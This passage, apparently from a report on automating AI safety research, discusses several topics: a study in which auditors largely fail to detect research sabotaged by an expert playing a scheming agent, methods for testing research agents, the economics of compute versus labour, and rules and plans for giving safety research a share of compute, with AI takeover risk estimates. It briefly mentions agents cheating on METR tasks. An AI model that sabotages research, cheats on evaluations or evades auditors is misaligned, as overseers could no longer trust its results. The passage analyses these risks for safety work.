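Shenoy and colleagues did this with ten new safety research questions. For each question, a human expert carried out the project honestly, then did it again while playing a scheming agent trying to reach a false conclusion. This produced ten honest projects and twelve sabotaged ones. The 25 auditors had up to 90 minutes for each project they checked. They also had the full record of the work, AI assistance, and as much compute as they wanted for rerunning code or trying new experiments.

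The auditors did little better than guessing at which projects had been sabotaged. If we pick one audit of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project at random, the auditor of the sabotaged project was more suspicious 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Auditors fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of cases, and nearly half of the 33 flaws were missed by every human auditor. Finding one serious flaw could also make an audit seem more thorough than it was. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified the same major flaw, but none of the five found two others.

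The best AI auditors probably did better than the human auditors, even though the AIs couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws, but with so few projects the difference could be due to chance.

Auditors would also raise many false alarms if sabotage were rare. At one level of suspicion in the study, they flagged sabotage in 51% of audits of sabotaged projects and 31% of audits of honest ones. If 100 of 10,000 projects were sabotaged and the rates stayed the same, they would flag 51 of those along with about 3,070 honest ones. Experts would have to investigate all of these alarms, and fewer than 2% would be real.

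The study tested auditors against a single saboteur, who knew the honest results in advance, which a real scheming agent might not. The auditors had 90 minutes to check projects that could take up to two weeks, and a developer could spend much longer on an important project. The auditors also saw only one version of each project. Someone with the honest version as well could have compared the conclusions and seen that something was wrong, which is a strong reason to combine audits with independent replication.

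Using more auditors also helped. Human auditors averaged 22% on a score that gives half credit for a partial diagnosis. Taking the best diagnosis of each flaw from the three to six people who checked each project raised the score to 47%. People and AI systems also found different flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two that no human had partly identified. But these combined scores assume that someone can pick the correct diagnosis out of all the reports, and auditors often had little confidence in their correct answers.

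Planted errors can also give a rough idea of how many unplanted errors remain. If reviewers find 20 of 100 planted errors and 5 unplanted ones, they have probably found about a fifth of the unplanted errors too, which suggests there were about 25 in total. The estimate will be too low if the agents' own mistakes are harder to find than the planted ones. This could happen because people tend to plant mistakes they can imagine, and an agent may make others. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent hide errors across a whole collection of papers while reviewers with AI assistance try to find them, which would also test whether reviewers notice flaws in how the papers fit together.

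### Comparing agents with unpublished human research

People can also test agents as Kirgis and colleagues did, by giving them a question whose answer researchers have found but not published. For conceptual research, Greenblatt and Larsen would use theoretical work from groups such as ARC.

The test can also start in the middle of a project. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes, code and meeting records up to some point and comparing what they do next with what the human researchers did. For example, the agents might get the records from just before the team realised its dataset was too small. If the agents keep using the dataset, the developer learns of a specific weakness in their judgement that a grade for a finished paper might not reveal.

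People can also use finished projects to test reviewers. Non-experts judge agents' answers with the help of debate or another method, and experts who know the real answers check how often the non-experts are right.

People's answers may also be wrong, so an agent that disagrees with them hasn't necessarily failed. An expert has to spend time working out why they disagree. Projects suitable for this test are scarce, especially in alignment theory. The test covers only questions that people were able to answer, so an agent could do well on all of them and still make mistakes on a problem that nobody has solved yet.

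### Seeing whether agents rediscover later findings

Published research can also work as a test if the agent has never seen it. Clymer suggests leaving everything written after 2020 out of an agent's training data and seeing how much of the alignment research from 2020 to 2025 it can discover.

The developer would first remove material from after 2020 from the training data, including older web pages that people have since updated, and train the model on the rest. It would then give the agents a problem as researchers understood it in 2020, without wording that hints at the solution. The agents could run experiments and write up their conclusions, and experts would compare these with what researchers later found.

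If the filtering worked and the agents make several important discoveries, memory can't explain their success. This would be much better evidence of research ability than a high score on a familiar benchmark. But the developer has to count wrong answers as well. Suppose the agents propose 200 ideas and 10 match important later findings. Someone in 2020 wouldn't have known which 10 to believe. The developer should ask agents to rank their ideas or say how likely each is to be right, then check whether the ideas that matched later findings were rated highly.

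The later record is incomplete too. An idea that nobody pursued between 2020 and 2025 might still be good, and the whole field might be wrong about one that became popular. The comparison is most useful where experiments have since settled the question.

Training a leading model from scratch for one test would be very expensive, and a model missing five years of data might be worse at research for reasons unrelated to judgement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models whose training data ends earlier. This is cheaper and makes more finished research available for testing, but the results may not apply to the agents the developer wants to use. Greenblatt and Larsen also mention making a model unlearn particular findings. This avoids a new training run, but the developer then has to establish that the model has really forgotten them.

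A discovery shows what an agent can do when it tries, but not that it will try equally hard, or report its findings honestly, when nobody knows the answer. A commenter on Clymer's post argues that the agent would have to be unable to distinguish original research from research that people know how to evaluate, and that hiding so much knowledge from it might make it useless for many kinds of research. Developers can reduce this problem by mixing recently finished, unpublished projects into the agents' ordinary work in the same format, so that agents can't easily tell which results someone will check against a known answer.

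## How much safety progress does more compute buy?

A developer that doubles the chips it gives to safety research will probably get less than twice as much research. The extra chips can run more agents and experiments, but they don't provide more experts to check the results, and agents that work on the same problem often repeat each other's work. How much the developer gains depends on how well agents can make up for whatever else is scarce. Economists have tried to measure this for capabilities research, with conflicting results, but for safety research there are only educated guesses.

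### A formula for research output

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that relates output to what goes into it. A simple one is:

output = labour^a × compute^(1−a)

Labour is the thinking, coding and writing done by people or agents. Compute means only the compute used for experiments. The exponent *a*, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters. If labour rises by 1%, output rises by about *a*%.

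Suppose a research area gets ten times as much labour but no extra chips for experiments. If *a* is 0.7, output rises by a factor of 10^0.7, or about 5. If *a* is 0.4, it rises by a factor of only 2.5.

| | Ten times the labour | Ten times the experiment compute | Ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.7 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 10 |
| *a* = 0.4 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 10 |

The values are invented, but they show why agents might help safety research more than capabilities research. If safety experiments need less compute, safety research is closer to the first row, and a sudden abundance of labour helps it twice as much.

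One way to estimate *a* is to look at budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company allocates its budget to get the most research, labour's share of spending equals *a*. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the same share held for capabilities research as a whole, *a* would be about 0.33, and ten times the labour would yield 2.2 times the output. But a company can misjudge what its researchers and chips are worth, in which case labour's share of spending reflects the company's beliefs and may differ from the true *a*.

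The formula also suggests how to divide chips between agents and experiments. If agents supply all the labour and *a* is 0.7, the developer should use 70 of its 100 safety chips to run agents and 30 for experiments. The split in the earlier example was 20 and 80, because each experiment needed one agent and four more chips. If the developer gets another 100 chips and keeps the same split, labour and experiments both double, and so does output. The formula is too optimistic in implying that safety progress rises in proportion to compute, because it leaves out some things that chips can't buy.

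### Judgement and duplicated work

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap treats research as the product of labour, compute and a third input, which includes wisdom, judgement and taste. Researchers need this third input to choose a question, or to see that a promising result came from a bad dataset. Suppose the exponents are 0.5 for labour, 0.2 for compute and 0.3 for judgement, and that all the judgement comes from the developer's six experts. Doubling the chips then doubles labour and compute but not judgement, so output rises by 62%.

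In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the Opus 4.8 agents seem to have been limited by judgement rather than compute. They left much of their budget unspent, so a larger one would probably not have changed their papers.

Duplicated work reduces the gain further. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) accounts for this by raising total research effort to an exponent of at most 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this exponent the "stepping-on-toes parameter". If the exponent is 0.8, doubling the chips in the last example raises output by 47%, and using ten times as many chips multiplies output by 3.6.

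Making one agent ten times faster avoids some of this loss. A fast agent can learn from its first attempt before it starts the second, while ten agents that start together may all try the same idea. Sharing results doesn't always prevent this, since nearly all the sycophancy proposals from Chen and colleagues' agents used the same basic technique.

Attempts that do differ also bring diminishing gains. Suppose the methods that agents invent for reducing some failure vary in quality, with a standard deviation of three points. The best of 150 methods will be about eight points better than the average one, and the best of 1,500 about ten, so the developer gains about two points by running ten times as many trials.

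Some problems also have little room left for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already runs at 50% of a chip's possible efficiency, so it can be made at most twice as fast. For one of the ten alignment failures, the agents' best method had already closed 96% of the gap on the benchmarks. More compute can't produce much more progress on those benchmarks, regardless of how much of the real problem remains.

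### Steps that don't get faster

Redwood Research suggests that AI systems only about as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times faster than people. Suppose a safety project takes 100 days, of which people spend 20 checking the work, and agents do everything else 30 times faster. The 80 days shrink to 2.7, but the checking still takes 20, so the project runs 4.4 times faster. Infinitely fast agents would only raise that to 5. If the developer instead halved the checking time, the project would take 12.7 days and run 7.9 times faster.

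Training runs can delay a project, just as people can. If ten of the 80 days were spent waiting for a training run that nobody could shorten, the project would run only 3.1 times faster.

The same thing can happen to a whole field. Cunningham and colleagues describe AI progress that depends on two kinds of algorithm, only one of which AI can improve. If each accounts for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes the kind it can improve 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by almost half and then stops falling. They call this a growth spurt. Safety research could have one too, if agents quickly ran every useful experiment on misaligned models but couldn't help decide whether the results applied to real schemers.

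More compute does little to help with research tasks that agents can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes two benefits of better AI technology. It gets more research labour from each unit of compute, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Buying chips is like the first benefit, in that it gives the developer more labour for tasks that agents can already do but can't make them competent at the others. The paper treats research tasks as complements, so a surplus of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

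### Can labour replace compute?

The simple formula assumes that more labour always helps, however few chips there are for experiments. Economists can relax this assumption by adding another number, the elasticity of substitution (σ). When σ is 0, labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, as in the earlier example. Below 1, they are complements, and with compute fixed, extra labour raises output only up to a limit. At exactly 1, this gives the simple formula. Above 1, they are substitutes, and labour can largely replace compute.

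This table gives the increase in output if labour grows and compute stays fixed. The two inputs start out equally important in each row.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

The last three rows are fairly close with ten times the labour but very different with 1,000 times, which a company with huge numbers of fast agents might have. We may therefore learn little from today's modest speedups about what happens later.

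Researchers with more time may need less compute, because they can design experiments better, discard bad ideas before testing them, and use small experiments to decide which large ones to run. But they still have to test whether an idea works, and for ideas about large models that may take a lot of compute.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how four companies responded to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies can easily replace researchers with compute, they should have bought far more compute per employee in response. If they need the two in fixed proportions, the price change should have made little difference. The data had 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

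In their first version, σ is 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. This implies that if the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee.

Their second version accounts for the growth of models. An experiment that was near the frontier in 2018 would be much less informative about a company's largest model in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu count how many near-frontier experiments a company can afford. The price of computation fell, but models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with labour. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra labour alone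 achieves nothing.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two estimates. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, and the result changed completely. They had to estimate many of the wages, and their employee numbers include people who don't do research. They also had no good data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did.

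The choice matters for the speed of a takeoff. Whitfill and Wu find that if σ is below 1, agents can't produce explosive progress on a fixed stock of chips unless improvements become easier to find as algorithms get better, which they consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, such progress is at least possible.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They would like companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Since that is expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Under the simple formula, a manager whose area has an *a* of 0.7 should expect 62% more output from doubling researchers and 23% more from doubling compute. With an *a* of 0.4, the answers would be 32% and 52%.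 A company could get a cheap first estimate for safety by asking the managers of its safety teams the same questions.

### Is the capabilities loop already sustaining itself?

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close capabilities research is to accelerating by itself, without any growth in staff or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Algorithms that need a third as much compute for the same result raise a model's score by about seven points. For research to accelerate by itself, those seven points have to roughly triple the company's research effort, or raise research productivity by about 15% per point.

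They estimate a point's current value by spreading the reported fourfold increase in output among Anthropic's staff over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value could be even lower. But they also think the value is rising and could cross the threshold soon.

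The calculation is rough because it assumes that research effort tripled each year and doesn't directly measure how much research improves when models get better. Still, it is mild evidence that the feedback loop in capabilities isn't yet strong enough for capabilities to pull far ahead of safety research without more chips or people. It doesn't estimate how fast safety research itself is speeding up.

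### Where companies' compute goes

Published figures on compute are sparse and don't agree. In early 2025, Greenblatt's rough impression was that OpenAI used a quarter of its compute to serve customers, a quarter for large training runs and half for experiments. He guessed that a company that had automated its research might use a fifth to run its AI workers, three fifths for experiments and a fifth for training, with almost nothing left for customers. He called these numbers very speculative. If they are about right, experiments at such a company would use three times as much compute as the AI workers that design them.

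Cunningham and colleagues report an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments, including any training that didn't directly produce a public model. Other researchers found similar proportions at Chinese companies. Whitfill and Wu's assumption implies 25% for research and 75% for training. They based it on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The sources may draw the line between research and training in different places. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect Whitfill and Wu's estimates if the ratio stayed constant, but the two splits differ so much that it's hard to be confident anyone knows whether it did.

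Even less is known about what companies spend on running agents for research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this spending and list it among the figures they would most like companies to publish. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which means the share was at most 1% at the start.

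Companies also keep adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. With an *a* of 0.4 and no extra labour, that growth alone would double a field's output in a year. Cases where labour grows explosively while compute stays fixed are therefore most relevant to a fast takeoff, when the important changes happen within months.

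### How far the results carry over to safety

In one of his estimates, Greenblatt sets the speedup in safety research equal to the speedup in AI research raised to the power 0.6. Safety research would then run 1.9 times faster when AI research runs 3 times faster, and 5.1 times faster when AI research runs 15 times faster. Over the period between those two points, he expects safety research to run about 3 times faster on average. After that, he expects safety to fall slightly further behind, because developers will find it harder to get good safety work out of the agents and to keep them under control.

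Greenblatt's estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it depends heavily on the exponent. At a speedup of 15, an exponent of 0.4 would give a safety speedup of 3.0, and an exponent of 0.8 would give 8.7. Agents will probably be worse at safety research, but it probably gains more from each unit of labour, and Greenblatt had to weigh one against the other.

The comparison depends heavily on whether the 0.6 already includes the second consideration. If it does, 15 and 5.1 describe how fast finished research arrives, and capabilities research moves about three times as fast as safety research. If the numbers describe only labour, 15 times the labour makes capabilities research 3.0 times faster with an *a* of 0.4, and 5.1 times the labour makes safety research 3.1 times faster with an *a* of 0.7. In that case, safety research's smaller need for compute would almost exactly offset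 the agents' weakness at it.

Redwood Research also expects labour to matter more, relative to compute, in the work that makes AI systems fit to take over decisions, so it hopes this work will become less of a burden as AI labour becomes abundant. Anthropic's figures for July 2026 are consistent with safety research being labour-intensive, since safety's share of AI-driven compute was about twice its share of total compute. Other explanations are possible, such as safety teams adopting agents sooner.

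One of the few direct accounts is *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, in which an interpretability researcher estimates that agents had recently made their work 1.5 to 2 times faster than a year before. They think better tools could raise this to 3 to 5 times within 6 to 12 months, even if AI models stopped improving. They expect the average speedup across safety research to be larger, because they consider their own mix of theory and experiments more conceptual than most safety work. But this is one person's estimate of their own productivity, and METR's research gives reason to distrust such estimates.

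Most forecasts don't help with the comparison because, as *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* points out, they treat AI research as a single field. In a 2025 study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, for example, experts gave a 20% chance that AI research would speed up threefold by 2029, and expert forecasters gave 8%.

Safety isn't a single field either, and an average could mislead a developer deciding where to put its chips. Agents are often worst at the research that needs the least compute. Suppose alignment theory has an *a* of 0.95, but agents multiply its useful labour by only 1.5. Theory then speeds up by a factor of about 1.5. If control research has an *a* of 0.6 and agents multiply its useful labour by 8, it speeds up by a factor of 3.5, despite needing more compute.

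Whitfill and Wu's second version also raises the question of whether safety experiments have to use models close to the frontier. Chen and colleagues' agents tested their ideas with little compute on small models, and most of the gains carried over to somewhat larger ones. If the same is true for more serious failures, agents can do a great deal of safety research with few chips. But if scheming appears only in the largest models, each realistic experiment may need a model of that size, and the agents will have to wait for the same scarce chips as everyone else.

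## What share of compute should safety research get, and when?

A company can settle each dispute over scarce chips as it comes up, or it can adopt a rule in advance. People have proposed four kinds of rule: a fixed percentage for safety, a period in which each new model works on safety first, a threshold that shifts compute to safety once a model crosses it, and a pause in which safety gets nearly all the compute.

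### Four kinds of rule

Suppose the developer with 1,000 chips gives safety research 5% of them whenever its rule doesn't require more. The last column shows the total compute safety research gets in a year, in months of full compute, each equal to using all 1,000 chips for one month.

| Rule | What the developer does | Months of full compute for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed percentage | 20% all year | 2.4 |
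| Safety first | Everything for a month after each of two new models, 5% otherwise | 2.5 |
| Threshold | 5% for eight months, then 60% after a model crosses the threshold | 2.8 |
| Pause | 5% for ten months, then 90% for two | 2.3 |

The numbers are invented so that the totals come out close. The rules differ in when the compute arrives and how each can fail. For example, if no model crosses the threshold, or nobody notices that one has, safety research gets 0.6 months instead of 2.8.

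A fixed percentage is the easiest rule to write down. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* calls for companies to commit "x%" of their compute to automated safety research, but doesn't suggest a value for x. A company also has to decide which compute the percentage applies to. Suppose it uses 250 chips to serve customers and 750 for research, and a fifth of the research chips run agents. Then 20% could mean 200 of all its chips, 150 of the research chips, or 30 of the chips running agents. A fixed share also doesn't change with new evidence of risk, so safety research would still get 20% in April even if a test in March showed a model scheming.

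Jan proposes that each new model spend its first month on safety research, which would give safety teams the best available researcher before anyone else has it. This could set capabilities research back less than the table suggests, because the capabilities teams could keep using the previous model in the meantime. But the rule depends on what counts as a new model. A developer that releases two models a year would give safety research two months. If it updates its model every few weeks, it would have to either give safety research nearly all its compute or decide that most updates don't count, which is much more likely.

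A pause gives safety the largest share and requires the most of everyone else. The scenario *AI 2040* recommends a version in which the United States and China agree to slow down together, deliberately holding back progress in algorithms while the world keeps building chips. One commenter would instead let algorithms improve while governments severely restrict the supply of chips, and guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years. Safety researchers would have plenty of chips for experiments under the first version and few under the second. Another commenter worries that someone could discover an algorithm efficient enough to make a dangerous system on modest hardware. This is a problem for any rule that only divides up compute, because such a rule restrains capabilities research only as far as that research needs chips.

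A long pause also has to survive changes of government and any loss of popular support. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that an agreement between the two countries would last only while both remained convinced that very fast AI progress carried an unacceptable risk of takeover. A company's own two-month pause has a similar weakness, because its leaders can end it whenever a rival releases something impressive.

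### Pacing

In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They did not specify what pacing would involve. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a threshold rule in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a paper for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

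In Fist and colleagues' version, experts first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crosses a threshold, the government encourages it to move compute and staff out of that research. Those resources can go to making AI systems safer, making society more resilient (for instance through better defences against engineered viruses), or what they call diffusion, which means running existing models for more people and building new applications.

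They give several examples of possible thresholds but propose none of them. One is a rate of improvement, such as how much models gain on unsaturated reasoning benchmarks from one version to the next. Another is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption method. A biology threshold could be a weapon that someone can make with commercially available equipment for less than a certain sum. A misalignment threshold could be the harm that misbehaving models cause over some period.

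The conditional form may help people who disagree about the future agree on a policy. Someone who thinks automated research will never speed up progress much can accept a threshold that only a large speedup would cross, because they expect it never to be crossed. Fist and colleagues don't think current automation justifies moving resources, but they want the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines now, including on how to divide resources between capabilities and safety and how to keep companies commercially viable during the change.

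However, the proposal is weaker than the threshold rule in the table. If a threshold were crossed, officials would consider moving resources, but no transfer would be automatic and safety research would have no set share. A company could also comply without doing any more safety research. Suppose the developer takes 300 chips out of automated capabilities research and uses them all to serve customers. Its capabilities research slows down, which gives the safety team more time, but the team still has only 50 chips. Companies will probably prefer this option because serving customers brings in revenue.

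Someone also has to measure whether a model has crossed the threshold. If the threshold had been a time horizon of 40 hours, METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol would have put the model well below it or far above it, depending on how METR counted cheating. The measurement also has to be quick, because in the most worrying cases that Fist and colleagues consider, jumps in ability as large as the one that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos could happen every week or even every day. If a committee then took two months to agree that a model had crossed the threshold, many more capable models would already have followed it.

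### The safety tax

A company could choose its share less arbitrarily if it knew how much safety work each advance in capabilities required. Redwood Research calls this requirement the deference-goodness tax, or safety tax for short. It compares the research effort needed to reach a certain level of capability with the effort needed to keep systems at that level trustworthy and wise enough to continue making good decisions and to build successors that are at least as trustworthy. Research effort includes both the compute that runs the agents and the compute for their experiments.

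If safety takes *t* times as much effort as capabilities, safety's share of the total is *t*/(1 + *t*). Suppose a developer could build a more powerful system in six months by putting all its research compute into capabilities. Giving safety its share stretches this to 6 × (1 + *t*) months. A rival that works at the same speed and ignores safety will build the system first unless the developer starts with a lead of 6*t* months.

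| Tax (*t*) | Safety's share | Months until the system is ready | Lead needed, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 6.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 9 | 3 |
| 1 | 50% | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 91% | 66 | 60 |

This treats progress as proportional to compute, which is too simple, but it explains why Redwood also expresses the tax as lead time. In one of its examples, a company needs three extra months to get safely through a period in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves on a fixed stock of chips. If the rest of Anthropic's research compute counts as capabilities research, the 6% that went to safety in its sample week would cover a tax of about 0.06.

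Nobody knows what *t* is. Redwood thinks it could be negligible if researchers find methods that keep working as systems get stronger, or it could be ten or more. It will probably change as systems become more capable, so a company might need to give safety research 10% of its compute one year and 60% the next. It also depends on how much risk the company accepts, since a company can always do less safety research and take more risk. The hardest problem is that people may have no good way to test whether a system is trustworthy enough. They could then do far too little safety research without finding out, or keep working on a problem they have already solved.

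Redwood defines the tax for the period after people have handed over the decisions, and assumes that the first handover went well. A company therefore also has to spend compute on the work that makes the first handover go well, and that work could need a larger share than any later work.

Redwood expects abundant AI labour to lower the tax, because safety research depends less on compute than capabilities research does. Suppose a capabilities advance takes one month of the developer's compute and the matching safety work takes two, so the tax, *t*, is 2. AI agents then give both kinds of research ten times the labour, while the number of chips for experiments stays the same. If research speed scales with labour to the power of 0.4 for capabilities and 0.7 for safety, capabilities research becomes 2.5 times faster and safety research 5 times faster. Each now takes 0.4 months, so the tax falls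 to 1 and safety's share of compute falls from 67% to 50%.

That calculation assumes agents are equally good at both. If they supply only four times as much useful labour for safety, safety research speeds up by a factor of 2.6 and the tax stays at about 1.9. So the tax will fall substantially only if agents become good at the safety work that people find hard to check.

### Spending early or late

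If later agents will get more safety research done with the same compute, a company might do best to wait. Giving safety 20% of compute for 12 months provides the equivalent of 2.4 months of full compute, while giving it nothing for ten months and then 90% for two provides only 1.8. But if the agents at the end of the year are twice as productive, those 1.8 months achieve as much as 3.6 months would with the earlier agents. In this example, waiting is better if the later agents are more than a third more productive.

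Growth in the number of chips also favours waiting. If the developer's stock of chips grew at the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for the world's AI computing capacity, it would be 3.3 times as large at the end of the year as at the start. Even if the agents didn't improve at all, the steady 20% would then provide as much compute as the original 1,000 chips running for 4.6 months, and the late burst would provide 5.4 months' worth. Later research can also use models more like the ones people are worried about.

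One reason to spend early is that some experiments take a long time however many chips the company has. If each experiment needs a six-week training run and depends on the result of the last one, a team can finish eight in a year but only one in two months. Even with ninety per cent of the company's chips for those two months, the team could run many versions of the first experiment side by side but would not have time to finish a second one based on the results.

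The agents also need test environments and trained graders, and a company that has neither could spend most of its two months preparing them. Redwood wants developers to start improving their tests of whether AI systems are fit to make decisions, before they are confident that the systems aren't scheming. Some of the results might not carry over to an honest system, but Redwood thinks the lessons about getting a model to use its full abilities probably would.

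Early work can make late work more productive, so a lab needn't choose between them. Suppose agents at the end of the year are 1.2 times as productive without preparation, and twice as productive if a team prepares for ten months with 5% of the chips. The late burst is then worth 2.2 months of full compute without preparation and 3.6 months with it, while the preparation uses half a month of full compute. A small early share followed by a late burst seems the most sensible pattern if the burst can be relied on.

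Companies may not follow through on plans to shift AI labour to safety later. According to the podcast episode *Every AI Company's Safety Plan is 'Use AI to Make AI Safe'*, an interview with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, companies say they will make this shift once AI is speeding up their research, but none has committed to a particular fraction. Competition could then make it irresistible to keep the agents on capabilities. In the example, a late burst worth 3.6 months beats a steady effort worth 2.4 months only if the company is more than two thirds likely to carry out the burst. Cotra recommends using the time before AI speeds up research for work that inherently takes a long time.

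Redwood also worries that developers may find it easier to keep building stronger models, possibly using safety as an excuse, than to work out how to hand work over to the models they already have. A company that says it is waiting for better agents before it starts serious safety research can always find a reason to wait for the next model. A plan to delay safety compute is therefore much more credible if the company has written down what share safety research will get, what event will trigger it, and who can call it off.

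### Plans A to E

How much compute a company can give safety research also depends on how much time it has and whether anyone with power wants it to use that time for safety. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, including a Plan E not named in the title, for situations ranging from a great deal of political will to almost none.

The last column gives the largest share of compute that safety research could get without the developer running out of time. It comes from applying the earlier formula to Greenblatt's time periods, again for a system that is six months away at full speed.

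| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | What they do | Largest safety share in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and keep the takeoff slow | 95% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Secure a lead and use it for focused safety work | 67 to 86% |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Spend the lead on safety, then hand over quickly and perhaps clumsily | 25 to 60% |
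| D | A small team inside a company | Very little | Get what research it can from limited compute and prepare a plausibly safe handoff | Whatever the leaders allow |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to increase political will | Close to zero |

If the tax were 10, the developer would need 60 months, which only Plan A would provide. If it were 0.3, even the shortest lead under Plan C would be enough. So the higher someone expects the tax to be, the less they can rely on company-led plans and the more they have to rely on governments.

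Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, tentatively about 45% under Plan D, and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and they don't show how much risk would remain if a company under Plan D doubled its safety team's chips and changed nothing else. Moving from Plan E to Plan A adds chips for safety, but also years of time, government enforcement and more careful leaders.

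He concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D. The ideal share of compute hardly matters to the small team in Plan D, because the team can't choose its share and has to decide what to do with a few per cent. That makes it more important to pick problems where a little compute can produce useful results, and to have proposals ready in case the leaders give the team more.

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh describes a similar set of plans that AI Futures Project uses internally. Under Plan B, nicknamed "burn the lead", the United States builds a lead of at least a year, develops the most capable systems that people can still control, and then uses the lead for automated alignment research. In the six-month example, a year's lead would be enough for a tax of 2.

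Marsh thinks this would be much worse than an international agreement, largely because of how the country would get its lead. It might have to race with China and sabotage Chinese projects, which could lead to war. It might also feel pressure to hand control to AI systems too early. Calculations of compute shares don't include these risks. An agreement that slows both countries down could provide the same year for safety work without the race, if each could verify that the other was complying. Marsh still considers Plans C and D the most likely and Plan A the least.

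A company with a comfortable lead still has to decide how much of it to use before handing over to AI systems. Redwood tentatively estimates a more than 90% chance that trustworthy AI systems would manage the remaining risks, given a good handover and perhaps a month of lead left. On that estimate, a company four months ahead could use three of those months to prepare the handover. But Redwood also expects companies to have a poor idea of how much time the AI systems will need.

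### What counts as safety research?

These shares only make sense if people can tell safety research from capabilities research. Jan, who sorted ten research areas into the two groups for his forecast, acknowledges that no area fits neatly into either. He also warns that several of his own ideas for automating safety research could accidentally speed up the automation of capabilities research. Training models to reason better about conceptual questions carries the same risk, as does making agents more reliable on tasks people can't easily check. Redwood expects commercial incentives to solve at least part of the reliability problem, because customers want reliable agents too.

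This gives companies an easy way to meet a target. Suppose the developer promises to raise safety's share from 5% to 20%, or from 50 chips to 200. It already uses 100 chips to train its models to hallucinate less and stop cheating on coding tasks. If it reclassifies that training as safety research, it has to add only 50 of the promised 150 chips. The developer can do this without lying, because the training does make the models safer in some ways.

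Outsiders would find this hard to detect. The Institute for Progress describes ways to check how a data centre is using its chips, such as measuring power consumption, which tends to follow a different pattern during training than when running a model. A company might be able to disguise the pattern, and even if it didn't, power measurements couldn't show why it was training the model. Fist and colleagues think it may be impossible in principle to verify a rule that allows reinforcement learning only for alignment, although they mention the option of having a trusted AI auditor approve each use.

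It is easier to verify that a data centre isn't training anything. Marsh wants the government to develop equipment that would restrict data centres to running models from an approved list. But agents that design better training methods are running a model, so the equipment would let them continue if their model was on the list, while preventing safety researchers from training a small model to lie so that they could test a lie detector on it.

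Pacing avoids part of the problem because it starts from a list of risky activities. Officials would have to decide whether a project was dangerous enough to restrict, without judging whether everything else counted as safety. They would still face hard cases, such as a project that teaches agents to find flaws in any kind of research.

A company could also replace each project's single label with answers to three questions: how much would it speed up safety research, how much would it speed up capabilities research, and would a product team have funded it anyway? Because of the last question, little of the developer's 100 chips of training against hallucination would count as safety research, while most of a project to detect scheming would, even if its tools also helped engineers find ordinary bugs. The answers would be rough, and the company would benefit from ones that made it look good,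 so they should come from someone outside the teams that want the chips.

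## What have developers promised, and what will happen by default?

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, and people who knew the team's work said it never received the promised compute.

### A fifth of the compute

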